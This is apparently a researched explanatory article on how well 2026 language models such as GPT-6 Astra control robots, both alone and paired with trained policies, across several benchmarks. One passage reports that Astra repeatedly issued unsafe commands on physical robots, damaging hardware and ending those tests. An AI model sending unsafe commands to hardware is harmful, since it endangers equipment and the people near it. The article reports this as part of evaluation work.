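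The split is sharper on individual tasks. On seven of the 42, Astra succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time while every trained policy stayed below 5 per cent. On eight others, Astra stayed below 5 per cent while the best policy reached at least 20 per cent. The table gives examples of both. Its last column gives the best policy's result on each task, so no single policy achieved all of these figures.

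| Task | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Best trained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place (push_T) | 60.0 | 0.7 |
| Arrange the largest number | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| Align blocks | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Solve an equation | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Match an opponent's mahjong tile (make_kong) | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Build a tower | 2.0 | 78.7 |
| Insert tubes into a rack (insert_tubes) | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| Play noughts and crosses | 0.0 | 58.7 |
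| Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0 | 42.0 |

Most of the tasks that Astra won require the robot to work out what an instruction means for the objects in front of it. Learning from demonstrations gives a policy little help with an equation it hasn't seen. The tasks Astra lost include two games, noughts and crosses and mahjong. A language model surely knows the rules of noughts and crosses, but the robot also has to put the piece on the board. In one mahjong attempt that Zhang and colleagues describe, Astra picked the correct tile, but it completed none of its 50 attempts at that task.

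When Astra failed, it often seemed to have understood the task. It lifted an object to the wrong height, approached from the wrong angle or corrected itself too late. It missed an object on a moving conveyor, failed to pass something from one hand to the other, and knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. Zhang and colleagues say it is weak in physical common sense, by which they mean an implicit grasp of contact, force and collisions. But they say they can't tell whether the failures come from missing knowledge, poor perception or a restrictive interface.

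Much of Astra's poor performance may be due to the interface. In this harness the model sees no new picture until a movement has finished, which would make it hard for any controller to catch a moving object. Astra scored 22.48 per cent when choosing one gripper position after another. When Si and colleagues let it write programs instead, with a small library of geometric functions, its success rate on RoboDojo more than doubled.

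Zhang and colleagues also tested how well Astra coped with altered camera images and arm movements, using eight scenes in which it had already picked up the right object. It succeeded in all eight with the images upside down and in six with them mirrored. With the coordinate axes reversed, so that the number for "forward" sent the gripper backward, it succeeded in four, and in one of these it wrote a note that it had got forward and back the wrong way round. (The tool's description of the permitted range also changed, which may have been a hint.) When every movement missed its target by about ten centimetres in a random direction, it still succeeded in three. Astra had only one attempt per scene, so these results can't establish which kind of interference was worst. But a robot replaying a stored sequence of movements would have had little chance with the axes reversed, so Astra must have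 been using what it saw. Its success rate fell when it was shown a demonstration before attempting the task.

### Poor sight, a single try and a running clock

The RoboDojo failures could have several causes. The model may misjudge where things are, or it may see well enough but be unable to predict what will happen when the gripper touches something. It also has no chance to practise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Embodied First Exam*.

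Wang and colleagues tested coding agents, which are language models in a harness that lets them write and run programs. Their benchmark has 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots, from single arms to humanoids and flying machines. The tasks include untying a knot, turning the page of a book and putting a tomato in a closed fridge. An agent could choose each movement itself, write a controller or train a policy. Separate software, which the agent couldn't alter, checked whether the agent had succeeded.

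Each task comes in up to three settings. In the Standard setting, the agent has roughly the information a real robot would have, from camera images with depth and joint readings, and by default it cannot reset the scene. The simulation pauses while the agent thinks. The Realtime setting is the same except that the simulation keeps running during that time. In the Privileged setting, the agent can read the exact position of every object from the simulator and restart the scene as often as it likes, so it can search by trial and error for a series of movements that works before submitting it. Wang and colleagues treat success in this setting as an approximate upper limit.

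The reported results cover the 456 hardest of 1,156 tasks. The researchers removed tasks that looked easy and tasks that GPT-6 Luna solved in a first screening, so an agent would score higher on the full set. The screening may also have lowered Astra's score, since Luna belongs to the same model family and probably solves similar tasks.

| Agent's model | Standard, 456 tests (%) | Privileged, 391 tests (%) | Realtime, 54 tests (%) |
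|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6 | 77.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1 | 42.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 37.6 | 7.4 |

Four weaker agents solved between 2.4 and 6.4 per cent of the Standard tests. No agent reached its token limit, so none failed for lack of tokens, though each task did have a time limit. Changing the harness shifted the same model's score by up to 12 percentage points, more than the gap between Astra and Opus in the Standard setting, so each score reflects the combination of model and harness.

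The three strongest agents solved 48 per cent of the Standard tests between them. They failed on partly different tests, so other current models solved some of the tests that Astra failed. But in the Privileged setting, Astra solved nearly every test that any agent solved.

#### What full access to the simulator adds

On the 391 tasks that exist in both settings, Astra solved 77 per cent with full access to the simulator and 30 per cent without it. So it can find movements that work for most of these tasks, but it usually fails when it has only one try and must rely on camera images alone.

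Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each advantage separately. They used the default version of each task, which is Standard for most tasks and Realtime for 53 in which timing is essential. With neither advantage, Astra solved 28 per cent of the tasks. It solved 45 per cent when it knew the exact state of every object, 53 per cent when it could restart the scene, and 68 per cent when it had both advantages, closing most of the gap to its Privileged score.

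Exact positions alone added 17 points, restarts alone added 25, and the two together added 40. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two advantages mostly helped with different tasks. Better cameras and vision could therefore bring a large improvement, but many failures would remain.

Some of those failures come at stages that need precision, which became much harder in the Standard setting. Restarts helped at these stages, but the exact state alone did not. For example, when the coffee robot fits a filter holder into a machine, it can know the position of both parts to the millimetre and still not know how the holder will twist when the metal edges meet. It might learn that from a few failed attempts. These results fit the diagnosis of weak physical common sense better than one of poor eyesight, but they don't prove it, because an agent that can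 restart without limit may stumble on a working movement without understanding why it works.

A robot in a real kitchen can reach for a cup again if it misses, but it can't restart the task with the cup intact if it knocks it to the floor and breaks it. The restart results are therefore more encouraging for training, which can be done in simulation, than for a single job in someone's home.

#### Where attempts break down

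To find out where agents fail, Wang and colleagues divided 427 of the tasks into stages. The fridge task has three: opening the fridge, putting the tomato inside, and closing the fridge. Other language models read the records of failed attempts and marked the stage where the agent first made a mistake it never corrected, or where something irreversible happened, such as a fall. In a task about bringing in groceries, for example, Opus 5.5 lost its balance while carrying the milk. Language models also reviewed these labels, so individual ones may be wrong.

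Different agents tended to fail at the same stage of a task, usually the first, and that stage tended to be the same in the Standard and Privileged settings. Stages that change a material or move the robot's whole body had the highest failure rates. Weaker agents often failed before making the necessary contact with an object.

The earlier coffee calculation used the same chance of success for every step and every retry. These results suggest that the chance varies, with one step in a task stopping nearly every attempt. A robot gains little from retrying that step in the same way. But a small improvement at that step can turn a task from nearly always failed to mostly solved, which may partly explain why scores in this field jump.

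Agents did worse in the Realtime setting, where the simulation keeps running, than in the Standard setting, where it waits for them. Of the 54 tasks with both versions, Astra solved 23 in Standard and 17 in Realtime, Opus 5.5 solved 10 and 4, and Argon solved 15 and 5. The share of these tasks that no agent solved rose from 50 per cent in Standard to 63 per cent in Realtime. Agents mostly chose their movements directly in Standard and wrote programs in Realtime. In a football task, only the agents that had trained a policy won.

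### On physical robots

Zhang and colleagues had planned to run Astra through RoboDojo's tests on real robots as well as in simulation, where collisions do no damage. They stopped the real-robot tests when Astra repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt. In the trials they kept, Astra seemed better at interpreting the tasks than at carrying them out safely.

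One of the demonstrations that made OpenAI's Astra model famous among roboticists was a painting. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave the model a robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five iterations it produced a remarkably good painting. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the arm cost about $150 and that Astra watched its progress through a camera. Painting suits a slow controller with imperfect aim, because the canvas stays still and a stroke slightly out of place rarely ruins the picture.

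机器之心 also reports two tests that show how much the required accuracy matters. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate for the block could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to almost 100 per cent. The observed rate, 95 per cent, is the same as the rate assumed for each of the ten steps in the coffee example. If one of those steps were as hard as fitting the puzzle piece, with a 10 per cent success rate, the chance of finishing without a mistake would drop from about 60 to about 6 per cent.

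A more abstract interface doesn't always help. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. When Astra chose movements itself from camera images, it succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, against 30 per cent for conventional robot software. It succeeded in only 25 per cent of attempts at the simpler test when it chose from predefined movements using text descriptions. SayCan-style menus made up for weaknesses in the language models of 2022, but for a model that can judge a scene from pictures, a menu may remove useful information. Toloka's test was small and covered one robot, so it doesn't show which interface is better in general.

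### The models of November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart in November 2026, and both are much more capable than the models in the tests above.

The clearest before-and-after comparison on real hardware comes from the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 benchmark, which has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot that involve grasping, coordinating the arms, using tools and handling soft materials. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts and that GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded in 41.2 per cent. XDOF repeats each task 30 times on six identical workstations, and people mark failed grasps and collisions by hand. Across 480 attempts, chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large.

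GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed on Ember-0. The other models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 attempts. Cloth is difficult because it has no fixed shape, so moving one corner shifts the rest. The model also improved on a broad range of other tasks in the benchmark, including pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach and tilting a tray so that a ball rolled into a bowl. XDOF expects models to reach the top of its scale soon.

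Artificial Analysis tested the new models on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. Scores were out of 100 and included credit for partial progress. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 and succeeded completely in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, with 43 full successes, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7, with 41.

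These models are good at some delicate work. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes on three of the ten tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. But all the models together succeeded in only five of 90 attempts to put one dish into a dishwasher rack. When the task was to move clothes from a chair into a washing machine, no model finished with any in the drum.

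People find it much easier to load a washing machine than to play a melody from instructions, but the piano is physically simpler for the robot. A piano key is rigid and stays in the same place relative to its neighbours, and nothing gets in the way of the finger. A shirt changes shape when the hand closes on it, and the hand then has to carry it through a round opening. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with the T-shirt on Ember-0 shows that it can handle soft materials in at least some tasks. However, the T-shirt and washing-machine tests use different robots, and a two-armed machine at a workstation doesn't have to carry cloth across a room.

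#### Playground's index

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one rating, the Robot Intelligence Index. It works like a chess rating, in which a model that leads a rival by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits if people believe the field is moving fast and needs measuring.

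On 23 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on the index and Claude Fable 5.2 second. For two years, the leader's odds of outscoring π0, the top model in October 2024, doubled about every five months. In September the doubling time fell to roughly five weeks, and the odds are now around 100 to 1. Playground describes this as a more than ninefold rise in relative capability in three months, after a 2.4-fold rise in the previous year.

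"Ninefold" is easy to misread because it refers to the odds of getting the higher score, which can grow much faster than the scores themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 317 points above GPT-6 Astra's, which corresponds to odds of about six to one, while its success rate on Ember-0 was about twice as high. Both figures can be right, but the success rate gives a better idea of how much more work the robot would get done.

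The five-week doubling also depends heavily on two releases. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points in eight days, roughly three-quarters of the rise over the three months. Trained robot policies have kept improving at the slower two-year pace. So far, a single jump in November would fit nearly as well as a steady exponential trend, though the exponential may turn out to be right.

Other measurements support the broad claim. Artificial Analysis ranked the same two models first and second in its humanoid results, which it published two days after Playground's article, too late to be included in the index. Ember-0 confirms a large gain on real hardware. Playground also offers a measure that doesn't depend on odds. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year,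 then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks during that year, but performance on them has improved sharply since, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record at fitting parts onto a cart is further evidence of this.

The reason for the jump matters for claims about general intelligence. Across 21 language models in the index, those that were better at programming were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). But GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above what its programming scores would predict, and Fable 5.2 is 190 points above. Accounting for a broader measure of general ability hardly changes this. Playground believes the companies have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, which means training them further on robot tasks, but it concedes that its public data can't identify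 the cause.

If Playground is right, the November results are weaker evidence than the September results of what general training gives a model, because a language model that has practised with robots is partly a trained robot policy. Calling its attempts zero-shot would be misleading. Playground's explanation remains a guess. Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, also recent models, still roughly fit the old relation between programming and robot control, so whatever improved the two leaders isn't common to all new models.

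### Speed and cost

Robots controlled by language models are also slow, which success rates don't show. In October 2026, before its humanoid test, Artificial Analysis had language models control physical robot arms in its laboratory for a benchmark called AA-Robotics v0.1. A task took about half an hour, roughly 90 times the 20 seconds or so that a person needs. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, according to the research group Epoch AI, so most of this delay comes from using a language model rather than from the motors.

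The delay is a nuisance for a robot arm at a table, but it rules out direct control of a robot that has to keep its balance, as Berman and colleagues calculated in July. The faster models of the autumn are still too slow. 机器之心 describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

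Model calls also cost money and take time. Toropov paid about $5 per attempt with Astra. At a wage of $20 an hour, that would buy 15 minutes of a person's time, far more than a person needs to pick out an object from a table. Toropov also had to adjust the set-up to allow for Astra's delays.

Frequent failures multiply the time and money spent on each completed task. On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. According to Playground, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model tokens. Playground projects that, at the pace of progress since September, the best model would complete nine in ten in a year's time, at about three minutes and $12 each, purely because the robot would fail less often. That makes sense only if today's figures include the failed attempts, so a single attempt must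 already take about three minutes and cost about $12.

The projection requires the odds of success to rise 81-fold, from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1. On Ember-0 they rose nearly threefold in two months, a rate that would produce the required rise in a little over eight months. By that standard Playground's forecast isn't far-fetched, though two models on one benchmark are weak evidence of a trend. If progress follows the older, slower pace, Playground expects about a quarter of the hardest tasks to succeed in a year.

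Even in the optimistic forecast, greater reliability can't bring the time much below three minutes or the price much below $12 once nearly every attempt succeeds. Going lower would require faster and cheaper model calls, or a robot that needs fewer calls because another system controls the movements between them.

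## Adding a fast learned controller

That other system is usually a trained policy, and a robot that walks needs a second policy to keep its balance. Suppose the coffee robot is a humanoid carrying a full mug to the table. The language model can keep track of the order, which included milk, but it is too slow to steer the hand around the kettle or keep the robot upright.

Designers therefore nest three layers. The language model sets a goal, such as "put the mug on the table", and later checks the camera images to see whether the mug is there. A VLA turns the goal and the latest images into a short sequence of movements. A balance controller, usually a smaller trained network, works out what every joint must do to carry out those movements without the robot falling. An arm bolted to a table doesn't need this third layer. Physical Intelligence's VLA, π0.5, can propose 50 movements at a time,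 which last one to two seconds at the usual 25 to 50 a second. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, a September 2026 study by the robotics company Galbot, the humanoids' balance controllers run 50 times a second, and the software that drives each joint runs 500 times a second.

The Galbot team also tried leaving out the middle layer. PASSAGE, a learned system, plans the walking motion of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, and a separate network moves the joints to follow the plan. On one obstacle course, the team replaced PASSAGE with GPT-6 Astra. In each call, Astra had to specify half a second of motion in 1,625 numbers, covering the body's height, tilt and speed and the position and velocity of 29 joints. With PASSAGE, the robot reached the goal in 13 seconds. With Astra, it fell on the first attempt and hardly moved on the next three. Before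 the fifth attempt, Astra received a recording of a walk from another course. The robot then got 2.6 metres closer to the goal and stopped 6.5 metres short.

Those last 30 seconds of motion took 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of waiting. PASSAGE makes a plan in about 0.08 seconds. The simulation paused during every call, so the delay doesn't explain why Astra couldn't produce numbers that resulted in a steady walk.

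### From a vision-language model to a VLA

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google turned one into a robot policy. PaLM-E, announced in March 2023, could take an image of a table and write "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller model on the robot then translated the sentence into movements. For RT-2, released that July, Google removed the smaller model and trained the large one to write the movements itself.

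This works because a movement can be written as a line of text. The team sent RT-2 a camera image and asked what the robot should do to move a Coke can. The model might output "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The numbers 128, 91 and 241 give a position for the gripper, the next three give its rotation, and 217 sets how far it opens. The robot made that small movement, sent a new image and got another line, dozens of times per task. The network was still predicting the next word, but it was trained on a new kind of text. That text was expensive to collect, because Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and over 17 months workers steered them through more than 130,000 tasks.

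In the best-known demonstration, the robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift when told to. Team member Karol Hausman pointed out that none of the robot data had included Swift. The robot must therefore have learned to recognize her from the web data and to move its arm from the kitchen data. Because it already knew the movement, the test showed that knowledge about pictures and names had transferred, but showed much less about physical skill. RT-2 did also handle unfamiliar objects and work in new kitchens.

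Hausman and several colleagues left Google to found Physical Intelligence. Its models have an added network that starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a whole stretch of motion. This is faster and smoother than spelling out one movement at a time, as RT-2 did. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that the company's π0.5 model trained on data from about 104 homes. It could then tidy bedrooms in homes it had never entered, nearly as well as a version trained in those homes, though it often needed more than one try.

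Google's current robots use the layered design. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu describe a "high-level brain" that talks to people, plans the steps of a task, can look things up with Google Search, and hands the movements to any VLA. Google released it in July together with a VLA that controls a whole humanoid "from feet to fingertips" (Google DeepMind, 2026), so in that system one network covers much of what a separate balance controller would do. A smaller VLA runs on the robot's own computer, which avoids the network delay that RT-2 had. Google DeepMind says it developed this smaller model from its Gemma language models and that a few hours of data are enough to adapt it to a new body (*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026). In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google calls its most capable VLA so far.

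Some evidence suggests that the broad training helps. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study that compared models trained on a single task with a broadly trained model that Toyota had then fine-tuned. The broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task, across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without π0.5

The Galbot team tested Astra on four sets of simulated tasks, both alone and as π0.5's supervisor. The first three rows give success rates, and the last gives a score out of 100 that includes credit for partial progress.

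| Tests | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 10 two-armed tasks (%) | 16 | 26 | 48 |
| RoboLab, 10 one-armed tasks (%) | 36 | 98 | 92 |
| RoboCasa365, 15 tasks on a mobile robot (%) | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Hands with fingers, 10 tasks (score) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

The RoboDojo gain over π0.5 is probably larger than it would be across the full benchmark, because the team drew six of the ten tasks from those where π0.5 did worst. The team also took π0.5's score from published results. The comparison between Astra alone and the pair is fairer, because both started from the same scenes. The pair scored far higher than Astra alone at folding clothes (100 against 40) and putting bottles in a bin (100 against 36), which both need two coordinated arms.

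On RoboLab, π0.5 hindered Astra. Most of those tasks require a single arm to pick up the right object and put it somewhere, which Astra could nearly always do without π0.5. π0.5 had no training on the tasks, and Astra apparently used some of its decisions to correct bad proposals.

The RoboCasa365 results show the same pattern more clearly, because the team grouped the tasks by whether π0.5 had been trained on them. Adding π0.5 helped Astra on familiar tasks but hurt it on new ones. On single-step tasks from π0.5's training, π0.5 alone succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts, Astra alone in 28 per cent and the pair in 52 per cent. On combinations of steps that were new to it, π0.5 succeeded in 4 per cent, Astra in 56 per cent and the pair in 36 per cent. Overall, the pair succeeded in 29 of 75 attempts and Astra alone in 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

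Supervision can also make the policy less successful than it is alone. On its own, π0.5 set a mug in place at a coffee machine in three of five attempts. Astra never succeeded at this task, with or without π0.5's help.

#### Fingers

The case for combining the two is clearest with robot hands that have fingers. At hanging up a mug, Astra alone scored 4 out of 100, π0.5 alone scored 62, and the two together scored 82. Astra supplied only 12 per cent of the pair's movements in these tests, mostly after π0.5 had missed or dropped something.

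Astra also corrected π0.5's movements in a separate test, in which two robot hands had to stack disks on a peg. During one attempt, π0.5 proposed releasing a disk that was still slightly above the stack. Astra kept hold of the disk, lowered it in short movements until it touched the stack, and then let π0.5 release it and withdraw. Astra and π0.5 completed five of ten attempts. In one failed attempt, Astra repeatedly made the same kind of correction, but the disk stayed tilted near the top of the peg.

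Astra did worst when it had to move an object within the hand. The team compared it with small policies, each trained on one such task by reinforcement learning. One task was to keep turning a block at a set speed for ten seconds. Neither controller dropped the block, but the trained policy kept it close to the target angle 63.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.4 per cent for Astra. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go while others hold on, but Astra mostly kept its grip.

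#### Navigation and humanoids

Navigation depends much less on a fast controller. The simulator carried out each of Astra's moves as a quarter-metre step or a 30-degree turn. Astra saw through one forward camera and had no map. It followed 92 per cent of 50 route descriptions and found the requested object in 82 per cent of 50 searches. The best specialised navigation systems in the comparison reached 72 and 66 per cent respectively. When Astra found the object, though, its route was roughly twice as long as necessary.

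On humanoids, Astra chose a walking speed and direction, or positions for the pelvis and wrists, and trained controllers turned these into movement. Across 30 tasks, it beat the best of three published reinforcement-learning methods on 13 and reached the benchmark's pass mark on six. The comparison with those methods isn't fair, because Astra had written guidance and exact information about the scene from the simulator. It never opened a door far enough to walk through. On another benchmark, which includes picking things up and passing a carton from hand to hand, it succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts. Some shaky handovers counted as successes because the rules did not require the carton to stay steady after the first hand let go.

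#### What assistance costs

On RoboDojo, the pair used 625 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over 50 attempts, while Astra alone used 1,132 million. The difference is proportionally larger per completed task, about 26 million tokens compared with 87 million, because the pair also succeeded more often. Nearly all of these tokens were earlier text and images that the model reread at each call, and providers usually charge less for those.

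Adding a policy doesn't always reduce the number of calls to the language model. On RoboCasa365, Astra and π0.5 together made 8,941 requests to the model, compared with 7,910 for Astra alone, even though π0.5 supplied over half of the pair's movements, because Astra still read and approved every proposal. The layered design's expected savings depend on letting the policy run for a while without the language model checking it, which is safe only if the policy rarely makes mistakes or can detect them.

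### RoboColiseum

Galbot studied one language model. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four in simulation on RoboColiseum in October, with the same harness and no task-specific advice. It compared them with the leading trained policies on the platform's public ranking.

| Track (score out of 100) | Best language model | Best listed policy |
|---|---|---|
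| Following instructions | 99 (GPT-6 Astra) | 90 |
| Spatial reasoning | 83 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 74 |
| General manipulation | 47 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 66 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 80 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87 |

In general manipulation, even the weakest of the four listed policies scored 63, well above every language model. Opus ranked third and Astra fourth by average score across the four tracks, both less than two points behind the leader.

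The instruction-following tasks also test grasping. The robot has to pick up the red block, or the object that suits a stated need, so Astra's score of 99 means that it could grasp simple objects almost every time. Objects that need a particular hold were harder. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, because they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps. None scored above 24 at pouring out a container of small parts.

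Huang and colleagues blame most of the manipulation failures on a poor sense of affordances, meaning what an object's shape lets someone do with it. When asked to hold a pot, Astra brought its two grippers in at bad angles. When the instructions explained how to grasp it, Astra took the pot by both handles and held it steadily, so it could evidently act on the advice but hadn't come up with it unprompted. This is only one case, but it is awkward for supporters of the combination, because a language model should be able to tell a robot what a handle is for.

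In November the platform added harder tracks. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight language models and three VLAs trained on 200 demonstrations of each task. All the scores are low because the scoring penalises policies that use too many steps and gives no credit for unfinished stages.

| Track (score out of 100) | Best language model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 33.0 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4.2 |
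| Same task on different robots | 18.0 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 10.0 |
| Whole-body coordination | 19.0 (GPT-6 Astra) | 13.9 |
| Hands with fingers | 5.2 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 16.8 |

The precision tasks include putting a straw into a cup and plugging in a network cable. Astra scored 23.6 on them, and no VLA reached 5. In September, Astra had trailed the trained policies at precision on RoboDojo. Precision may therefore be a less fixed weakness of language models than that earlier result suggested, though the tasks are different. The result for hands agrees with Galbot's. Yin and colleagues warn that training and accounting differ too much for a controlled comparison. The policies that led the October table also don't appear in this table.

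### The shortage of robot data

Many roboticists doubt that a language model can ever supply physical skill, because its abilities come from an enormous amount of text, and nobody has kept comparable records of what hands feel and how hard they push. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, has called this a 100,000-year data gap, since a person reading day and night would need about that long to get through a large language model's training text. Google's 13 robots collected data for RT-2 over 17 months, which would amount to only about 18 years of experience even if they had never stopped. An hour of reading and an hour of robot work don't contain the same amount of information, so the comparison is rough, but a better measure is unlikely to close a gap that size.

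Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, thinks the problem is the kind of data as well as the amount. Companies hope that humanoids will learn dexterity from videos of people at work, but videos don't record touch, which a human hand senses with about 17,000 receptors. On this view, videos of a million people screwing lids onto jars wouldn't show a robot how they know when the thread has caught.

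Sergey Levine, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes a related argument about substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation, human video and hand-held grippers that record people's movements. He calls them sporks, after the utensil that works poorly as both a spoon and a fork, and thinks they can supplement real data but not replace it. He argues that more capable models are better at distinguishing the substitute from the real thing, so less of what they learn from one carries over to the other, and that hiding the difference from a model makes it less capable. One reader replied that tennis players build most of their skill in drills and then adjust quickly to real opponents. Levine's company collects real robot data, so it stands to gain if he is right.

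#### What direct control says about the gap

On RoboLab, Astra succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts, while three policies trained on real robot demonstrations succeeded in 34 to 36 per cent. Astra also led the RoboDojo ranking. If physical skill could come only from robot data, it should have done much worse than policies that had such data. Unless OpenAI trained Astra on a lot of robot data without disclosing it, text and images must contain much of what a robot needs to pick things up and put them in the right place. Goldberg's figure measures how little robot data exists, and it is weaker evidence than it seems of how much a robot needs.

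Astra is still poor at turning a block in the fingers, gripping the rim of a bowl and anything else where the contact keeps changing, which is close to what Brooks would predict. But the policies that beat it at turning the block learned by trial and error, without recordings of human touch. Practice in simulation can evidently supply some of the missing experience, one task at a time. The tests were also in simulation, so they don't settle Levine's doubt about how well such skill carries over to real hands.

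The need for touch sensors is also less certain than it was. The designer of a set of household challenges, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after many demonstrations. According to Rivière and Denain, the company collected under nine hours of data for most of the challenges, and its robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average. In the key challenge, the robot took about five times as long as a person. It also lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks.

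Rivière and Denain regard this inability to carry a skill over to new objects and places as the main obstacle to useful robots. In February 2026 they graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially. All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot use. Warehouse picking, with success rates above 99 per cent, was the only one of the eleven handling tasks to get that far. Cooking a simple meal and assembling IKEA furniture were still at the earliest stage. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to tolerance for error, since a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass. The grades predate the autumn's results, which improved most on simple handling and would probably raise several of them.

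Levine's answer to the shortage is to let working robots collect the data. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a "self-improvement flywheel" is near, in which robots good enough to sell gather the experience that makes the next ones better. It can start only if people want to buy robots that still fail fairly often. His median estimate for robots that run a household by themselves is 2030. He again puts learning from real-world use at the centre of the field's next phase in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026).

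### Does the language model add only planning?

A sceptic can accept all the combined results and still credit the physical skill to the trained policy. On this view, the language model interprets the request and tells the policy what to do. The humanoid tests fit this view well, because Astra chose a speed and a heading, and trained controllers moved the legs. When the Galbot team changed only the rhythm of the gait, a scripted walk with the same speed command scored 747 instead of 706, so part of any walking score depends on how the controller is tuned.

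The foreman description fits handling tasks less well. Astra scored 98 per cent on RoboLab without any trained policy, using only ordinary software to turn gripper positions into joint angles. It also did better without π0.5 than with it on the unfamiliar RoboCasa365 combinations. Lowering a disk until it touches the stack involves correcting a movement, which a foreman who only planned could not have done.

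It is harder to say how much of the pair's success came from better plans and how much from better movements. On RoboCasa365, Astra rewrote π0.5's instructions in 66 of 75 attempts and also supplied 45 per cent of the movements, but the team measured only the combined effect. An experiment could separate the two effects by letting Astra only reword instructions in one version and only correct movements in another. If rewording alone gave nearly the whole gain, the sceptic would be right about that benchmark. Another useful test would be to replace Astra with a weaker model while keeping the same π0.5. Anthropic ran a similar test with MolmoAct in July, and only the strongest model solved a substantial share of the tasks that the policy couldn't do.

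The objection also assumes that the trained policy gained nothing from language models. RT-2 was a vision-language model before it was trained as a robot policy, and it used knowledge from the web to find Taylor Swift's photograph. Some of the ability that the sceptic credits to the specialised policy therefore came from the same kind of general training as the language model directing it. This defence doesn't apply to the small policies that turned the block in the hand, which each learned a single task. Planning wasn't the main difficulty there, since Astra had the target angle and a secure grip, and the block still turned too slowly.

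## Learning from experience when the model does not change

Suppose the coffee robot spends ten minutes on Monday finding out that it has to lift the handle to open a cupboard door that sticks. On Tuesday it calls the same model over the API, with the same weights. The company that runs the model sets those weights, so a day's work in one kitchen doesn't change them unless the company later trains on the robot's logs. This is a serious objection to calling such a robot a step towards general intelligence. People get better at a job by doing it, and Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of general intelligence leaves out motor skill, still give a tenth of their score to storing new long-term memories.

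A robot can store what it learns outside the model's weights, though the objection is correct that the weights do not change. Earlier pictures and results can stay in the model's input during an attempt. The harness can also save notes, recordings and programs and load them for later attempts. Tests in the autumn of 2026 measured how much a robot can learn with only these two kinds of memory.

### Memory within an attempt

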